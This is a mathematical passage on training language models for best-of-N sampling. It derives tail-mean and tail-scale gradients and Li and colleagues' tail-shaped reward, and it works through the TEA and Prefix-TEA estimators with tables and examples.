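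$$\big|V_N - (\mu + \tilde c_N\,\sigma)\big| \le C\,(1 - 2\alpha)^N.$$

The constant $C$ depends only on $\alpha$ and the bound on $\mathbb{E}[R^4]$. The factor $(1-2\alpha)^N$ is the probability that all $N$ completions fall in the bottom $1-2\alpha$ of the reward distribution. If each completion's reward is paired with the value at the same percentile of the Gaussian curve, the two are equal whenever that percentile lies in the top $2\alpha$. The highest reward therefore equals the highest Gaussian value if at least one completion falls in the top $2\alpha$.

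For $\alpha = 0.25$, the constants are $z \approx 0.67$, $\lambda \approx 1.27$ and $\sqrt{\delta} \approx 0.49$.

| $N$ | $c_N$ | $\tilde c_N$ | $(1-2\alpha)^N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | −0.49 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.31 | 0.004 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.01 | 0.00002 |
| 128 | 2.59 | 2.69 | below $10^{-38}$ |
| 512 | 3.04 | 3.61 | below $10^{-154}$ |

At $N = 128$, a one-point increase in tail scale raises best-of-N reward about 2.7 times as much as a one-point increase in tail mean. The coefficient $c_N$ grows slowly from there, because it is at most $\sqrt{2\ln N}$.

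The coefficient is negative for $N$ up to 6, where the expected maximum is below the average of the best quarter. If the tail scale grows while the tail mean stays fixed, the threshold and the median both fall, and a best-of-4 system loses more from this than it gains from the higher extremes. The error bound is also weak at small $N$, since four completions all land in the lower half with probability 1/16. With a smaller $\alpha$, the coefficient stays negative up to a larger $N$, such as $N = 15$ for $\alpha = 0.1$. The approximation therefore suits an $N$ several times larger than $1/\alpha$.

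### Predicting best-of-N from a few completions

The same three researchers first used this idea for forecasting, with no training involved. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, estimate the best-of-N reward from $m$ completions, where $m$ is much smaller than $N$. Their method takes the best fraction $\alpha$ of the sampled rewards, computes their mean and variance, solves the two equations above for $a$ and $s$, and predicts $a + c_N s$. If the upper $2\alpha$ of rewards is Gaussian, the prediction error is, with high probability, at most a constant times

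$$\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{m}} + (1-\alpha)^N.$$

The first term comes from estimating the tail statistics with few samples. Raising $N$ from 128 to 512 increases it by only 13%, but halving it takes four times as many completions. The theorem thus allows a long extrapolation with little added sampling error, provided that the curve is Gaussian over the whole extrapolated range. A method that only smooths the sampled rewards into a density extrapolates poorly, because it has no model of the rewards beyond the observed range.

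The initial evidence for the Gaussian shape came from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Li and colleagues took two unfinished solutions to one problem, had the model complete each 5,000 times, and scored the results with a reward model. A Gaussian curve fitted to the top 20% of rewards gave $R^2$ values of 0.996 and 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.985 and 0.971 for a Gaussian fitted to all the rewards. In nine other cases, they judged from plots that the tails followed a Gaussian curve even though the rest of the distribution was skewed or had several peaks.

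The forecasts can also guide a search. The program writes several 100-token openings, completes each one a few dozen times, predicts each opening's best-of-N reward, and uses the remaining completions on the most promising opening. With 1,000 completions per problem, the small model's highest rewards on the 30 AIME 2024 problems totaled 120.2, compared with 92.9 for ordinary best-of-1,000. In a separate comparison with 500 completions, choosing the opening by predicted best-of-N reward gave a total of 91.2, compared with 61.5 when choosing by mean reward.

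These totals support looking at the tail instead of the mean, but their exact size is uncertain. For a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the paper reports two different totals for ordinary best-of-1,000 on the same problems, 247.1 and 337.9. The search results also show only whether the forecasts rank openings usefully, because forecasts that were too low by the same amount for every opening would lead to the same choice.

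### How Gaussian real reward tails are

Training needs the Gaussian-tail assumption to hold for the rewards of complete answers to a prompt. Those answers can begin with many different openings, and their combined rewards might not have a Gaussian tail even if the rewards for each opening did. Li and colleagues therefore checked 500 prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of instructions for chat models, using the same small Llama model. For each prompt they drew a quantile plot, which plots the percentiles of the sampled rewards against those of a standard normal distribution. Gaussian rewards give a straight line with intercept $a$ and slope $s$.

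The median $R^2$ of the straight-line fit between the 80th and 99th percentiles was 0.98. The share of prompts with an $R^2$ of at least 0.95 was 82% for the untrained model and 85% to 86% after training on mean reward or on the upper tail. The derivation needs the straight-line shape to hold throughout training, and training evidently didn't destroy it.

The fitted range leaves gaps at both ends. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the Gaussian assumption starts at the 50th percentile, but the check starts at the 80th. The lower gap matters little when $N$ is large. If the Gaussian shape held only in the top quarter, the error factor would be $0.75^N$, which is still negligible at $N = 128$.

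The gap above the 99th percentile is more serious, because most winning completions fall there. The best of 128 completions exceeds the 99th percentile 72% of the time, and the best of 512 does so more than 99% of the time. The evaluation drew 256 completions per prompt, so only two or three rewards per prompt lie in that region.

A high $R^2$ is also weak evidence of a Gaussian tail. Percentiles always rise, so many curves look nearly straight over a short range. The table below applies the same fit to exact percentiles of four standard distributions. It also gives the coefficient that would make "tail mean plus a multiple of tail scale" exactly right for each distribution at $\alpha = 0.25$. Every family whose members differ only in location and scale has such a coefficient, so assuming the wrong tail shape is equivalent to using the wrong $\tilde c_N$.

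| Reward distribution | $R^2$, 80th to 99th percentile | Exact coefficient, $N=16$ | $N=128$ | $N=512$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.00 | 1.01 | 2.69 | 3.61 |
| Exponential | 0.99 | 0.99 | 3.05 | 4.43 |
| Uniform (bounded) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.62 | 1.71 |
| Pareto, exponent 3 (heavy tail) | 0.94 | 0.77 | 3.24 | 6.15 |

An $R^2$ above 0.95 on most prompts is evidence against tails like the last two, but it doesn't distinguish a Gaussian tail from an exponential one, in which very high rewards are more common. If the true tail were exponential, the Gaussian coefficient would be 12% too low at $N = 128$ and 19% too low at $N = 512$. Errors of that size are too large for a precise forecast, but in training they would only shift some weight between tail mean and tail scale. The Gaussian assumption seems adequate for this reward model at $N = 128$, but less certain as $N$ grows.

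### Heavy, bounded and two-valued rewards

Other reward functions could have different tails. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, extreme values become rare so slowly that the maximum grows roughly as a power of $N$, as in the Pareto row. The evidence so far suggests that reward models seldom behave this way. According to *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026), Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of two reward models in 2024 and found them light.

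The upper tail can also have a different shape beyond the range used to fit it. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct responses had a higher average reward, but incorrect ones often had a wider spread. In those cases, the rewards for one problem are a mixture of two distributions, and the wider one dominates at the far end. A line fitted up to the 99th percentile may then mostly describe correct responses, even when the highest of 512 rewards belongs to an incorrect one.

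Many reward functions, such as a judge that grades from 1 to 10, have a maximum, so the Gaussian formula can predict impossible values. For rewards spread uniformly between 0 and 1, it predicts a best-of-128 reward of 1.07. No single bounded shape fits every prompt either. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) scaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and found that the density of responses towards the maximum varied widely across 500 prompts with 1,024 responses each. A training program could in principle estimate the shape for each prompt, but Hsu and colleagues warn that their estimator can be very noisy with fewer than 50 samples, and many training groups are no larger than that.

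The approximation fails when rewards can only be 0 or 1. In the earlier example, with 10% of completions correct and a tail mean of 0.4 at $\alpha = 0.25$, the tail scale is 0.49, and the formula gives a best-of-128 reward of 1.72. The true value is pass@128, which can't exceed 1 and is almost exactly 1 here. Li and colleagues suggest that other tail models with a few parameters could replace the Gaussian, but a continuous curve can't describe a checker with only two outputs.

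## The gradient of tail scale and the tail-shaped reward

To train on $\mu + \tilde c_N \sigma$, we need the gradients of both the tail mean $\mu$ and the tail scale $\sigma$. Both are averages of score functions over the upper tail, so they combine into a single weight for each completion. Oddly, for large $N$, most of the completions in the best quarter get a negative weight, lower than the weight of the worst completions.

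### Differentiating the tail variance

The variance is easier to differentiate than its square root. For one prompt with continuous rewards,

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_r^\infty (u-\mu)^2 f_\theta(u)\,du.$$

An update changes this quantity in three ways. It changes the density $f_\theta$, it moves the threshold $r$, and it moves the tail mean $\mu$ from which we measure the deviations. The derivative has one term for each:

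$$\nabla_\theta\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\int_r^\infty (u-\mu)^2\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(u)\,du \;-\; (r-\mu)^2 f_\theta(r)\,\nabla_\theta r \;-\; 2\,\nabla_\theta\mu\int_r^\infty (u-\mu)\,f_\theta(u)\,du\right].$$

The last term is zero. Since $\mu$ is the average reward of exactly the completions in the integral, their deviations from it cancel out. The middle term is the boundary term from the tail-mean derivation, with $(r-\mu)^2$ in place of $r$. The tail always holds a fraction $\alpha$ of completions, so $f_\theta(r)\nabla_\theta r$ again equals $\int_r^\infty \nabla_\theta f_\theta(u)\,du$. Substituting this and applying the score-function identity gives

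$$\nabla_\theta\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{R\ge r\}\,\big((R-\mu)^2-(r-\mu)^2\big)\,S\Big].$$

Furman and Landsman (2006) point out in *Tail Variance Premium with Applications for Elliptical Portfolio of Risks* that the tail variance is the smallest average squared distance between the tail values and any single number. The minimum is at $\mu$, so a small change in $\mu$ has no first-order effect, which is another way to see why the movement of $\mu$ drops out.

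This cancellation saves computation because the tail variance needs only one set of samples. By contrast, the downside *semi-variance* averages the squared shortfalls of rewards below the overall mean. Its boundary term vanishes because the shortfall at the boundary is zero, but the shortfalls all have the same sign and can't cancel, so the gradient of the overall mean stays in the formula. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) therefore uses a second set of samples to estimate that gradient.

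The boundary term $(r-\mu)^2$ gives a completion exactly at the threshold zero weight in the tail-variance gradient, the same weight it has in the tail-mean gradient. Without this term, that completion would get a large positive weight for being far from the tail mean, and training would promote the worst completions in the tail.

### From variance to scale

Since $\nabla\sigma^2 = 2\sigma\nabla\sigma$, dividing by $2\sigma$ gives the gradient of the tail scale, provided that $\sigma$ is above zero:

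$$\nabla_\theta\sigma = \frac{1}{2\alpha\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{R\ge r\}\,\big((R-\mu)^2-(r-\mu)^2\big)\,S\Big].$$

If rewards are normally distributed with mean $a$ and standard deviation $s$, the tail scale of the best quarter is $0.49s$, so its derivative should be 0 with respect to $a$ and 0.49 with respect to $s$. The gradient formula gives both values.

Policy gradients for a mean combined with a measure of spread are more than a decade old. *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2012) derived them for objectives that involve both the expected cost of a policy and the variance of that cost, with finance as a main application. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) came closer to the upper-tail objective by covering the mean plus a multiple of the upper semi-deviation, which is the root-mean-square excess above the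 overall mean. Variance and upper semi-deviation measure spread relative to the whole distribution, so neither has a fraction $\alpha$ to choose or a moving threshold.

### One weight per completion

Adding $\tilde c_N$ times the tail-scale gradient to the tail-mean gradient gives the central formula of Li and colleagues:

$$\nabla_\theta(\mu+\tilde c_N\sigma) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{R\ge r\}\,\tilde R(R)\,S\big], \qquad \tilde R(u) = (u-r)+\frac{\tilde c_N}{2\sigma}\Big[(u-\mu)^2-(r-\mu)^2\Big].$$

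The function $\tilde R$ is the *tail-shaped reward*. It applies only to completions at or above the threshold, and the others have zero weight. The KL penalty stays a separate term, as in mean-reward training.

Because $\tilde R(r) = 0$, the weight doesn't jump at the threshold. As with the tail mean, a program can therefore floor the rewards at $r$, apply $\tilde R$, divide by $\alpha$, and run an ordinary policy-gradient update. It has to recompute $r$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ before each update, then hold them constant during it because the derivation already accounts for how they change.

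Insurers face a similar problem when they price a policy that pays only for large losses. Furman and Landsman give an example of two risks, one normal and one with a heavier tail, whose losses both average 1,334 in the worst 3% of cases, so the tail mean can't distinguish them. One of the prices they propose is the tail mean plus a multiple of the tail's standard deviation, which is the same expression as $\mu + \tilde c_N\sigma$ with losses in place of rewards.

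They also prove two properties of this price that are useful for training. Adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the price, and multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the price by that number. As a result, adding 100 to every reward leaves the weights unchanged, and doubling every reward doubles them. Prompts with widely spread rewards therefore get larger updates, as they do under GRPO but not under GRPO-Z.

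### The negative region above the threshold

The tail-shaped reward is a quadratic function, and one of its zeros is at the threshold. Since $(u-\mu)^2-(r-\mu)^2 = (u-r)(u+r-2\mu)$, it factors as

$$\tilde R(u) = (u-r)\left[1+\frac{\tilde c_N\,(u+r-2\mu)}{2\sigma}\right].$$

The second zero is where the bracket vanishes:

$$u^* = 2\mu - r - \frac{2\sigma}{\tilde c_N}.$$

When $\tilde c_N$ is positive, the curve opens upward, so $\tilde R$ is negative between its zeros. The second zero is above the threshold if $\tilde c_N > \sigma/(\mu-r)$. In that case, completions with rewards between $r$ and $u^*$ have negative weights.

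Consider $\alpha = 0.25$ and $N = 128$, the default settings of Li and colleagues, for which $\tilde c_N = 2.69$. For a Gaussian tail, the threshold is $(\lambda - z)/\sqrt\delta = 1.21$ tail scales below the tail mean, so

$$u^* = \mu + \left(1.21-\frac{2}{2.69}\right)\sigma \approx \mu+0.47\,\sigma.$$

This is 1.50 standard deviations above the centre of the underlying Gaussian, and 6.6% of completions lie higher. The other 18.4% in the best quarter have negative weights. In a group of 64 completions, about 16 belong to the tail, but only about four of them would get a positive weight.

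The negative weights come from a reduction in the tail's spread. When an update adds a little probability at a reward $u$ just above the threshold $r$, completions at $u$ in effect replace completions at $r$ in the tail. This raises the tail mean slightly but narrows the tail, because the replaced completions were 1.21 tail scales below the mean and accounted for much of the spread, while the new ones are closer to the mean. At $N = 128$, a loss of tail scale counts 2.69 times as much as an equal gain in tail mean.

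The weight is lowest at $\mu - 0.37\sigma$, around the 86th percentile. For each unit of probability exchanged there, and before the division by $\alpha$, the tail mean contributes a gain of $0.84\sigma$ and the tail scale a loss of $1.80\sigma$. Higher up, the balance shifts:

- From the 75th to the 93rd percentile, the loss of spread outweighs the gain in mean.
- From the 93rd to the 97th, an added completion still narrows the tail, but the gain in mean is larger.
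- Above the 97th, an added completion raises both statistics. This range begins at $2\mu - r$, which is as far above the tail mean as the threshold is below it.

This effect can be severe. In the earlier group of twelve completions, the best three rewards were 8, 10 and 14, which give tail estimates of $r = 8$, $\mu = 10.67$ and $\sigma = 2.49$. The tail-mean weights of these three completions were 0, 8 and 24. With $N = 128$, their tail-shaped weights are 0, −6.4 and 32.6, so the second-best completion gets a lower weight than the nine worst, which all have a weight of 0.

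The objective itself has the same defect. Suppose the completion with a reward of 8 improves to 9 and nothing else changes. The tail mean rises from 10.67 to 11, but the tail scale falls from 2.49 to 2.16, so $\mu + 2.69\sigma$ drops from 17.4 to 16.8. Furman, Wang and Zitikis (2017) criticize this kind of risk measure because it is not monotone, which means that a risk that is larger in every case can get a smaller value.

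### How the shape changes with N

The number of completions sampled at deployment affects the tail-shaped reward only through $\tilde c_N$. The table assumes a Gaussian tail and $\alpha = 0.25$, and its last column includes the division by $\alpha$.

| $N$ | $\tilde c_N$ | Weight is positive above | Completions with positive weight | Lowest weight in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.31 | $r$ | 25% | 0 |
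| 16 | 1.01 | $\mu - 0.77\sigma$ | 19% | $-0.1\sigma$ |
| 32 | 1.62 | $\mu - 0.02\sigma$ | 10% | $-1.2\sigma$ |
| 64 | 2.18 | $\mu + 0.30\sigma$ | 7.8% | $-2.5\sigma$ |
| 128 | 2.69 | $\mu + 0.47\sigma$ | 6.6% | $-3.8\sigma$ |
| 512 | 3.61 | $\mu + 0.66\sigma$ | 5.5% | $-6.3\sigma$ |

When $\tilde c_N = 0$, the quadratic part disappears and the weight is $(u-r)/\alpha$, as in pure tail-mean training. For $\alpha = 0.25$, this almost happens at $N = 6$, where the expected maximum is 1.267 and the tail mean is 1.271. For slightly larger $N$, the weight curves upwards but stays positive throughout the tail.

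For a Gaussian tail and the best quarter of samples, the negative region first appears at $N = 14$. The condition $\tilde c_N > \sigma/(\mu-r)$ simplifies to $c_N > 1/(\lambda-z)$, and the right-hand side is 1.676. The table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 1.668 for $c_{13}$ and 1.703 for $c_{14}$. The region appears later for smaller $\alpha$, at $N = 36$ when $\alpha = 0.1$.

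Below $N = 6$ the coefficient is negative and the curve opens downwards. At $N = 4$ the weight peaks near the 99th percentile and then falls, so the very best completions are reinforced less than slightly worse ones, which would never benefit a best-of-4 system.

Making $N$ very large has little effect on which completions get positive weights. As $N$ grows without limit, the second zero approaches $2\mu - r$, and 3.1% of completions lie above that point. Even with a million completions per prompt, roughly the best 4% would still get positive weights. Reducing $\alpha$ has a stronger effect. With $N = 128$, only 3.4% of completions have positive weights at $\alpha = 0.1$, compared with 6.6% at $\alpha = 0.25$.

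### Comparison with mean reward and exact best-of-N

Mean-reward training uses a straight line, so an improvement of one point changes the weight equally everywhere in the reward distribution. We can also compute the exact weight for best-of-$N$. By symmetry among the $N$ completions,

$$\nabla_\theta V_N = N\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(R, M_{N-1})\,S\big],$$

where $M_{N-1}$ is the highest reward among $N-1$ other completions. Li and colleagues use the same weight, up to a constant factor and a baseline, as a standard for judging estimators. Its slope at reward $u$ is $N$ times the probability that all the other completions have rewards below $u$. The slope is never negative, so the exact weight never falls as reward rises.

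The next table compares four weights for policy A, whose rewards are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The exact weight includes a constant baseline, chosen so that very poor completions get 0. Because the choice of constant is arbitrary, only differences within a column matter.

| Percentile of the completion | Mean reward | Tail mean | Tail-shaped, $N=128$ | Exact best-of-128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
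| 10th | −1.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50th | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80th | 0.84 | 0.7 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 90th | 1.28 | 2.4 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 95th | 1.64 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 0.01 |
| 99th | 2.33 | 6.6 | 14.9 | 7.1 |
| 99.9th | 3.09 | 9.7 | 42 | 68 |

Mean-reward training favors a completion at the 90th percentile much more than one at the 10th. For best-of-128, the difference between them hardly matters because neither is likely to be the highest of 128. The tail-shaped reward scores the 10th-percentile completion above the 90th-percentile one. It also gives more weight than the exact formula does to completions at the 95th and 99th percentiles, and less to those at the 99.9th.

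The last two columns nevertheless produce the same expected update if the Gaussian-tail assumption holds. The assumption covers every setting of the model's parameters, so an update can change the upper part of the reward distribution only by changing $a$ and $s$. Both columns then give the gradient of $a + c_N s$, apart from a negligible error. An update therefore cannot make completions at the 90th percentile more common without also changing how common those at the 99.9th are. A surplus at the 90th is evidence of a smaller $s$, and therefore of fewer exceptional completions.

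The tail-shaped reward has a practical advantage over the exact weight in small groups. The exact weight depends almost entirely on the top few percent of completions, and 53% of groups of 64 have no completion above the 99th percentile. The tail-shaped reward uses all 16 completions in the tail, including those that are useful only for estimating how wide the tail is.

But a language model has billions of parameters, so an update can raise the probability of one good completion without rescaling the whole tail. The exact objective then doesn't justify the negative weights. They may also do harm, because lowering the probability of a good answer could make similar but better answers less likely too. In their training runs, Li and colleagues set negative weights to zero before subtracting the group average.

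### What depends on the Gaussian assumption

The derivations of $\nabla\mu$ and $\nabla\sigma$ do not use the shape of the tail, so they hold for any continuous reward distribution whose tail has a finite variance, subject to the usual smoothness conditions. In the tail-shaped reward, the Gaussian assumption affects only the value of $\tilde c_N$.

The percentages above depend somewhat on the Gaussian shape. In an exponential tail, the threshold is exactly one tail scale below the tail mean, instead of 1.21. For $N = 128$, 7.1% of completions would have positive weights with the Gaussian coefficient, and 6.5% with the correct exponential coefficient of 3.05. The percentages are more sensitive when rewards are bounded. If the rewards are uniformly distributed, the Gaussian coefficient gives positive weights to 5.4% of completions and the correct one to 8.9%. All four cases have a negative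 region, so it comes from rewarding spread within the tail, not from the Gaussian shape.

The tail scale is undefined when the variance is infinite. Furman and colleagues object that many insurance and financial risks appear to have a finite mean but an infinite variance. This is less of a concern for language models because the tails measured so far in reward models are light.

Rewards of 0 and 1 cause a different problem. Suppose we define the tail by quantiles, as before, so that correct completions make up a share $q = p/\alpha$ of it while $p$ is below $\alpha$. The tail mean is then $q$ and the tail scale is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is largest when half the tail is correct. The gradient formulas still work, and each correct completion gets the weight

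$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left[1+\frac{\tilde c_N(1-2q)}{2\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\right].$$

With $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\tilde c_N = 2.69$, this weight is negative once $q$ exceeds 0.67, which corresponds to a success rate of 17%. Between success rates of 17% and 25%, training would make correct answers less likely, because a tail with fewer correct answers has more spread. Tail-mean training, by contrast, keeps improving the model until its success rate reaches 25%.

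## Estimating the tail gradient from a few completions per prompt

The tail-shaped reward depends on the threshold, tail mean and tail scale of the model's reward distribution. These are unknown for a real prompt, so training has to estimate them from the same few dozen completions it uses for the update. Li and colleagues plug the sample values into the formula and call the result *Tail-Extrapolated Advantage*, or TEA. In a small group, TEA often reinforces only the single best completion.

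### The TEA procedure

For each prompt, a training program takes these steps:

1. Sample $m$ completions from the current model and compute their rewards $R_1, \dots, R_m$.
2. Select the best $q = \lceil \alpha m \rceil$ rewards. Set $\hat r$ to the lowest of them, $\hat\mu$ to their average and $\hat\sigma$ to their standard deviation. If $\hat\sigma$ is below a small floor $\varepsilon_\sigma$, use the floor instead.
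3. Give each completion with $R_i \ge \hat r$ the raw weight below, and give the others zero.
4. Replace negative weights with zero.
5. Subtract the group's average weight from every completion, including those with zero weight.
6. Multiply each completion's score function by its advantage, average over the group, apply the KL penalty and update the model.

The raw weight in step 3 is the tail-shaped reward divided by $\alpha$, with estimates in place of the true values:

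$$A_i^{\text{raw}} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\left[(R_i - \hat r) + \frac{\tilde c_N}{2\hat\sigma}\Big((R_i - \hat\mu)^2 - (\hat r - \hat\mu)^2\Big)\right].$$

Steps 4 and 5 turn it into the final advantage, where $(z)_+$ means the larger of $z$ and 0:

$$A_i^{\text{TEA}} = (A_i^{\text{raw}})_+ - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m (A_j^{\text{raw}})_+.$$

Sampling, scoring and the update step are the same as in GRPO, so the extra computation is a sort and a little arithmetic per group.

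### A group of sixteen completions

Suppose sixteen completions have rewards 10, 7, 6, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, −2 and −2. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the tail consists of the best four. The estimates are $\hat r = 5$, $\hat\mu = 7$ and $\hat\sigma = 1.87$, and $\tilde c_N$ is about 2.7 for $N = 128$. The completion with a reward of 7 is exactly at the tail mean, so its raw weight is

$$4\left[(7-5) + \frac{2.7}{2 \times 1.87}\,(0 - 4)\right] = 4\,(2 - 2.89) \approx -3.5.$$

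The table compares four rules. The columns for the tail mean and raw TEA show weights before centring.

| Reward | GRPO | Tail mean only | Raw TEA | Final TEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.25 | 20 | 34.4 | 32.3 |
| 7 | 4.25 | 8 | −3.5 | −2.2 |
| 6 | 3.25 | 4 | −4.7 | −2.2 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 | −2.2 |
| 4 (two) | 1.25 | 0 | 0 | −2.2 |
| 3 (two) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −2.2 |
| 2 (two) | −0.75 | 0 | 0 | −2.2 |
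| 1 (two) | −1.75 | 0 | 0 | −2.2 |
| 0 (two) | −2.75 | 0 | 0 | −2.2 |
| −2 (two) | −4.75 | 0 | 0 | −2.2 |

TEA reinforces only the completion with a reward of 10. The second-best completion, with a reward of 7, gets the same negative advantage as the two worst. GRPO reinforces eight of the sixteen completions, and tail-mean training would reinforce three after centring.

Without step 4, the near misses would get even lower weights. Centring the raw weights gives −5.2 to the completion with a reward of 7 and −6.3 to the one with a reward of 6, compared with −1.6 for the completions outside the tail.

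TEA can reinforce more than one completion if several have rewards close to the highest. If the second-best reward were 9 instead of 7, the top two completions would both get positive raw weights, about 20 and 5.5. But in the earlier Gaussian-tail calculation, only 6.6% of completions get a positive weight, which is about one in a group of sixteen.

TEA's advantages also tend to be larger than GRPO's. The best completion here has an advantage of 32.3, compared with 7.25 under GRPO, so the same KL penalty $\beta$ restrains a TEA update less. Two runs at equal $\beta$ therefore differ in the relative strength of the KL penalty as well as in the shape of the weights.

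### Errors from using so few completions

With 16 completions, the fourth-highest reward is a rough estimate of the 75th percentile. The share of the model's completions that would score above it averages 23.5%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 64 completions, the average is 24.6% and the standard deviation is about 5 points. The estimated threshold falls below the median, where the Gaussian assumption no longer applies, in about 1% of groups of 16 and hardly ever in groups of 64.

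The estimates are also biased. For policy A, whose rewards are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the fourth-highest of sixteen rewards averages 0.76, above the true threshold of 0.67. The best four rewards average 1.20, below the true tail mean of 1.27. The estimated excess over the threshold is therefore too small on average.

Much of this bias arises because the lowest completion in the tail sets the threshold and so always has zero excess. For the linear part of the weight, subtracting the fifth-highest reward instead of the fourth would give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a slightly different objective, the expected average of the best four rewards out of sixteen. The fifth is the right comparison because removing any one of the best four would move it into the tail. For policy A, using the lowest reward in the tail as the threshold makes the linear part's estimate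 of the gradient with respect to the mean about a quarter too small at $m = 16$ and 6% too small at $m = 64$.

Li and colleagues bound the error of the whole raw estimator $\hat g_m$. If $g$ is the true gradient of $\mu + \tilde c_N\sigma$ for one prompt, then for large enough $m$,

$$\big\|\mathbb{E}[\hat g_m] - g\big\| \le C\,\frac{\sqrt{\log N}}{m}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big\|\hat g_m - \mathbb{E}[\hat g_m]\big\|^2 \le C\,\frac{\log N}{m}.$$

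The left-hand inequality bounds the bias, which is the error that would remain after averaging over many groups, and the right-hand inequality bounds the variance. The proof assumes that the tail is Gaussian, that its scale never falls below some positive minimum, and that score functions are bounded. The constant $C$ doesn't depend on $N$.

The logarithms come from the slow growth of $\tilde c_N$. Raising the target from 128 to 512 increases the bias bound by only 13% and the variance bound by 29%, whereas halving $m$ doubles both.

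Tamar and colleagues earlier proved a weaker bias bound, of order $1/\sqrt m$, for the tail mean with an estimated threshold. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends their bound to a threshold estimated from only part of the batch. The faster rate of Li and colleagues also covers the tail scale, but it requires a Gaussian tail, which the other two results do not.

Bias matters more than variance in large batches, because averaging over prompts reduces random errors but not systematic ones. The convergence theorem of Li and colleagues makes this explicit. After $T$ updates with learning rate $\gamma$ and $P$ prompts per batch, the average squared length of the objective's gradient is at most a constant times

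$$\frac{\text{initial gap}}{\gamma T} + \frac{\log N}{m^2} + \gamma\,\frac{\log N + \beta^2}{P}.$$

The initial gap is how far the objective starts below its maximum. More updates shrink the first term, and a larger batch or a smaller learning rate shrinks the last one. The middle term comes from the bias, and only more completions per prompt can reduce it.

### From the raw estimator to the one used in training

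The theorems cover the raw weights, but the training runs replaced negative weights with zero. This changes the expected update, however many completions are used. The change is modest when the tail is Gaussian. For policy A, with known tail statistics and $N = 128$, the raw weights give the correct gradient of 1 with respect to the mean $a$ and 2.59 with respect to the standard deviation $s$. With negative weights set to zero, the values are 1.24 and 2.63. The update still weights $s$ more than twice as heavily as $a$, whereas mean-reward training gives $s$ no weight.

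Centring adds a smaller error. Subtracting the group average only rescales the expected gradient in GRPO, but its effect in TEA is less simple because TEA's weights depend on the whole group. The error is of order $1/m$, the same as the bias in the theorem. Ramasubramanian and colleagues found an exact version of this effect for their own estimator, whose objective depends on the group size. With $m$ completions, centring makes their estimator unbiased for the objective with group size $m - 1$.

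Li and colleagues also tested the trained version of TEA. They stored 512 completions for each prompt from an untrained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, treated the rewards of those completions as the full reward distribution, and computed the exact best-of-128 gradient from it. They then compared the direction of this exact gradient with that of each method's gradient from a group of $m$ completions, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The table includes the best result among five other rules designed for best-of-N.

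| Completions per prompt | GRPO | Best of five other rules | TEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 64 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 96 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

TEA has the highest similarity at every group size. GRPO hardly improves with more completions because it estimates the gradient of the mean reward. The results average over only 32 prompts and cover one layer of the network before any training, so they don't show whether the advantage persists as the model changes. But they are better evidence for the practical estimator than the theorems, since they were measured with negative weights removed and don't assume a Gaussian tail.

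### Prefix-TEA

*Prefix-TEA* is a second estimator, designed to cancel most of the bias. Li and colleagues prove that a version of the estimator that uses $n$ completions has an expected value of the form

$$g + \frac{b}{n} + \text{terms of order } \frac{1}{n^2},$$

where $b$ is unknown but doesn't depend on $n$, apart from rounding in the size of the tail. The leading errors from 64 and 32 completions are then $b/64$ and $b/32$. Doubling the 64-completion estimate and subtracting the 32-completion one cancels them without anyone having to know $b$. Statisticians call this kind of correction a generalized jackknife.

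Prefix-TEA applies the correction to overlapping parts of one group. For $m = 64$, it computes separate estimates from the first 40, the first 48, the first 56 and all 64 completions, then adds them with these weights:

| Prefix size $n_j$ | 40 | 48 | 56 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight $w_j$ | −1.829 | −0.154 | 1.043 | 1.941 |

The weights add up to 1, which preserves the true gradient, and satisfy $\sum_j w_j/n_j = 0$, which cancels the leading bias. Many sets of four weights satisfy both conditions, and Prefix-TEA uses the one with the smallest sum of squares. All four prefix sizes are multiples of 4, so a quarter of each prefix is a whole number of completions and rounding doesn't change $b$ from one prefix to another.

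Each prefix has its own threshold, tail mean and tail scale. The program computes the raw weights within each prefix, sets the negative ones to zero and multiplies the rest by $w_j \cdot 64/n_j$. It then adds up the results for each completion and subtracts the mean over all 64 completions.

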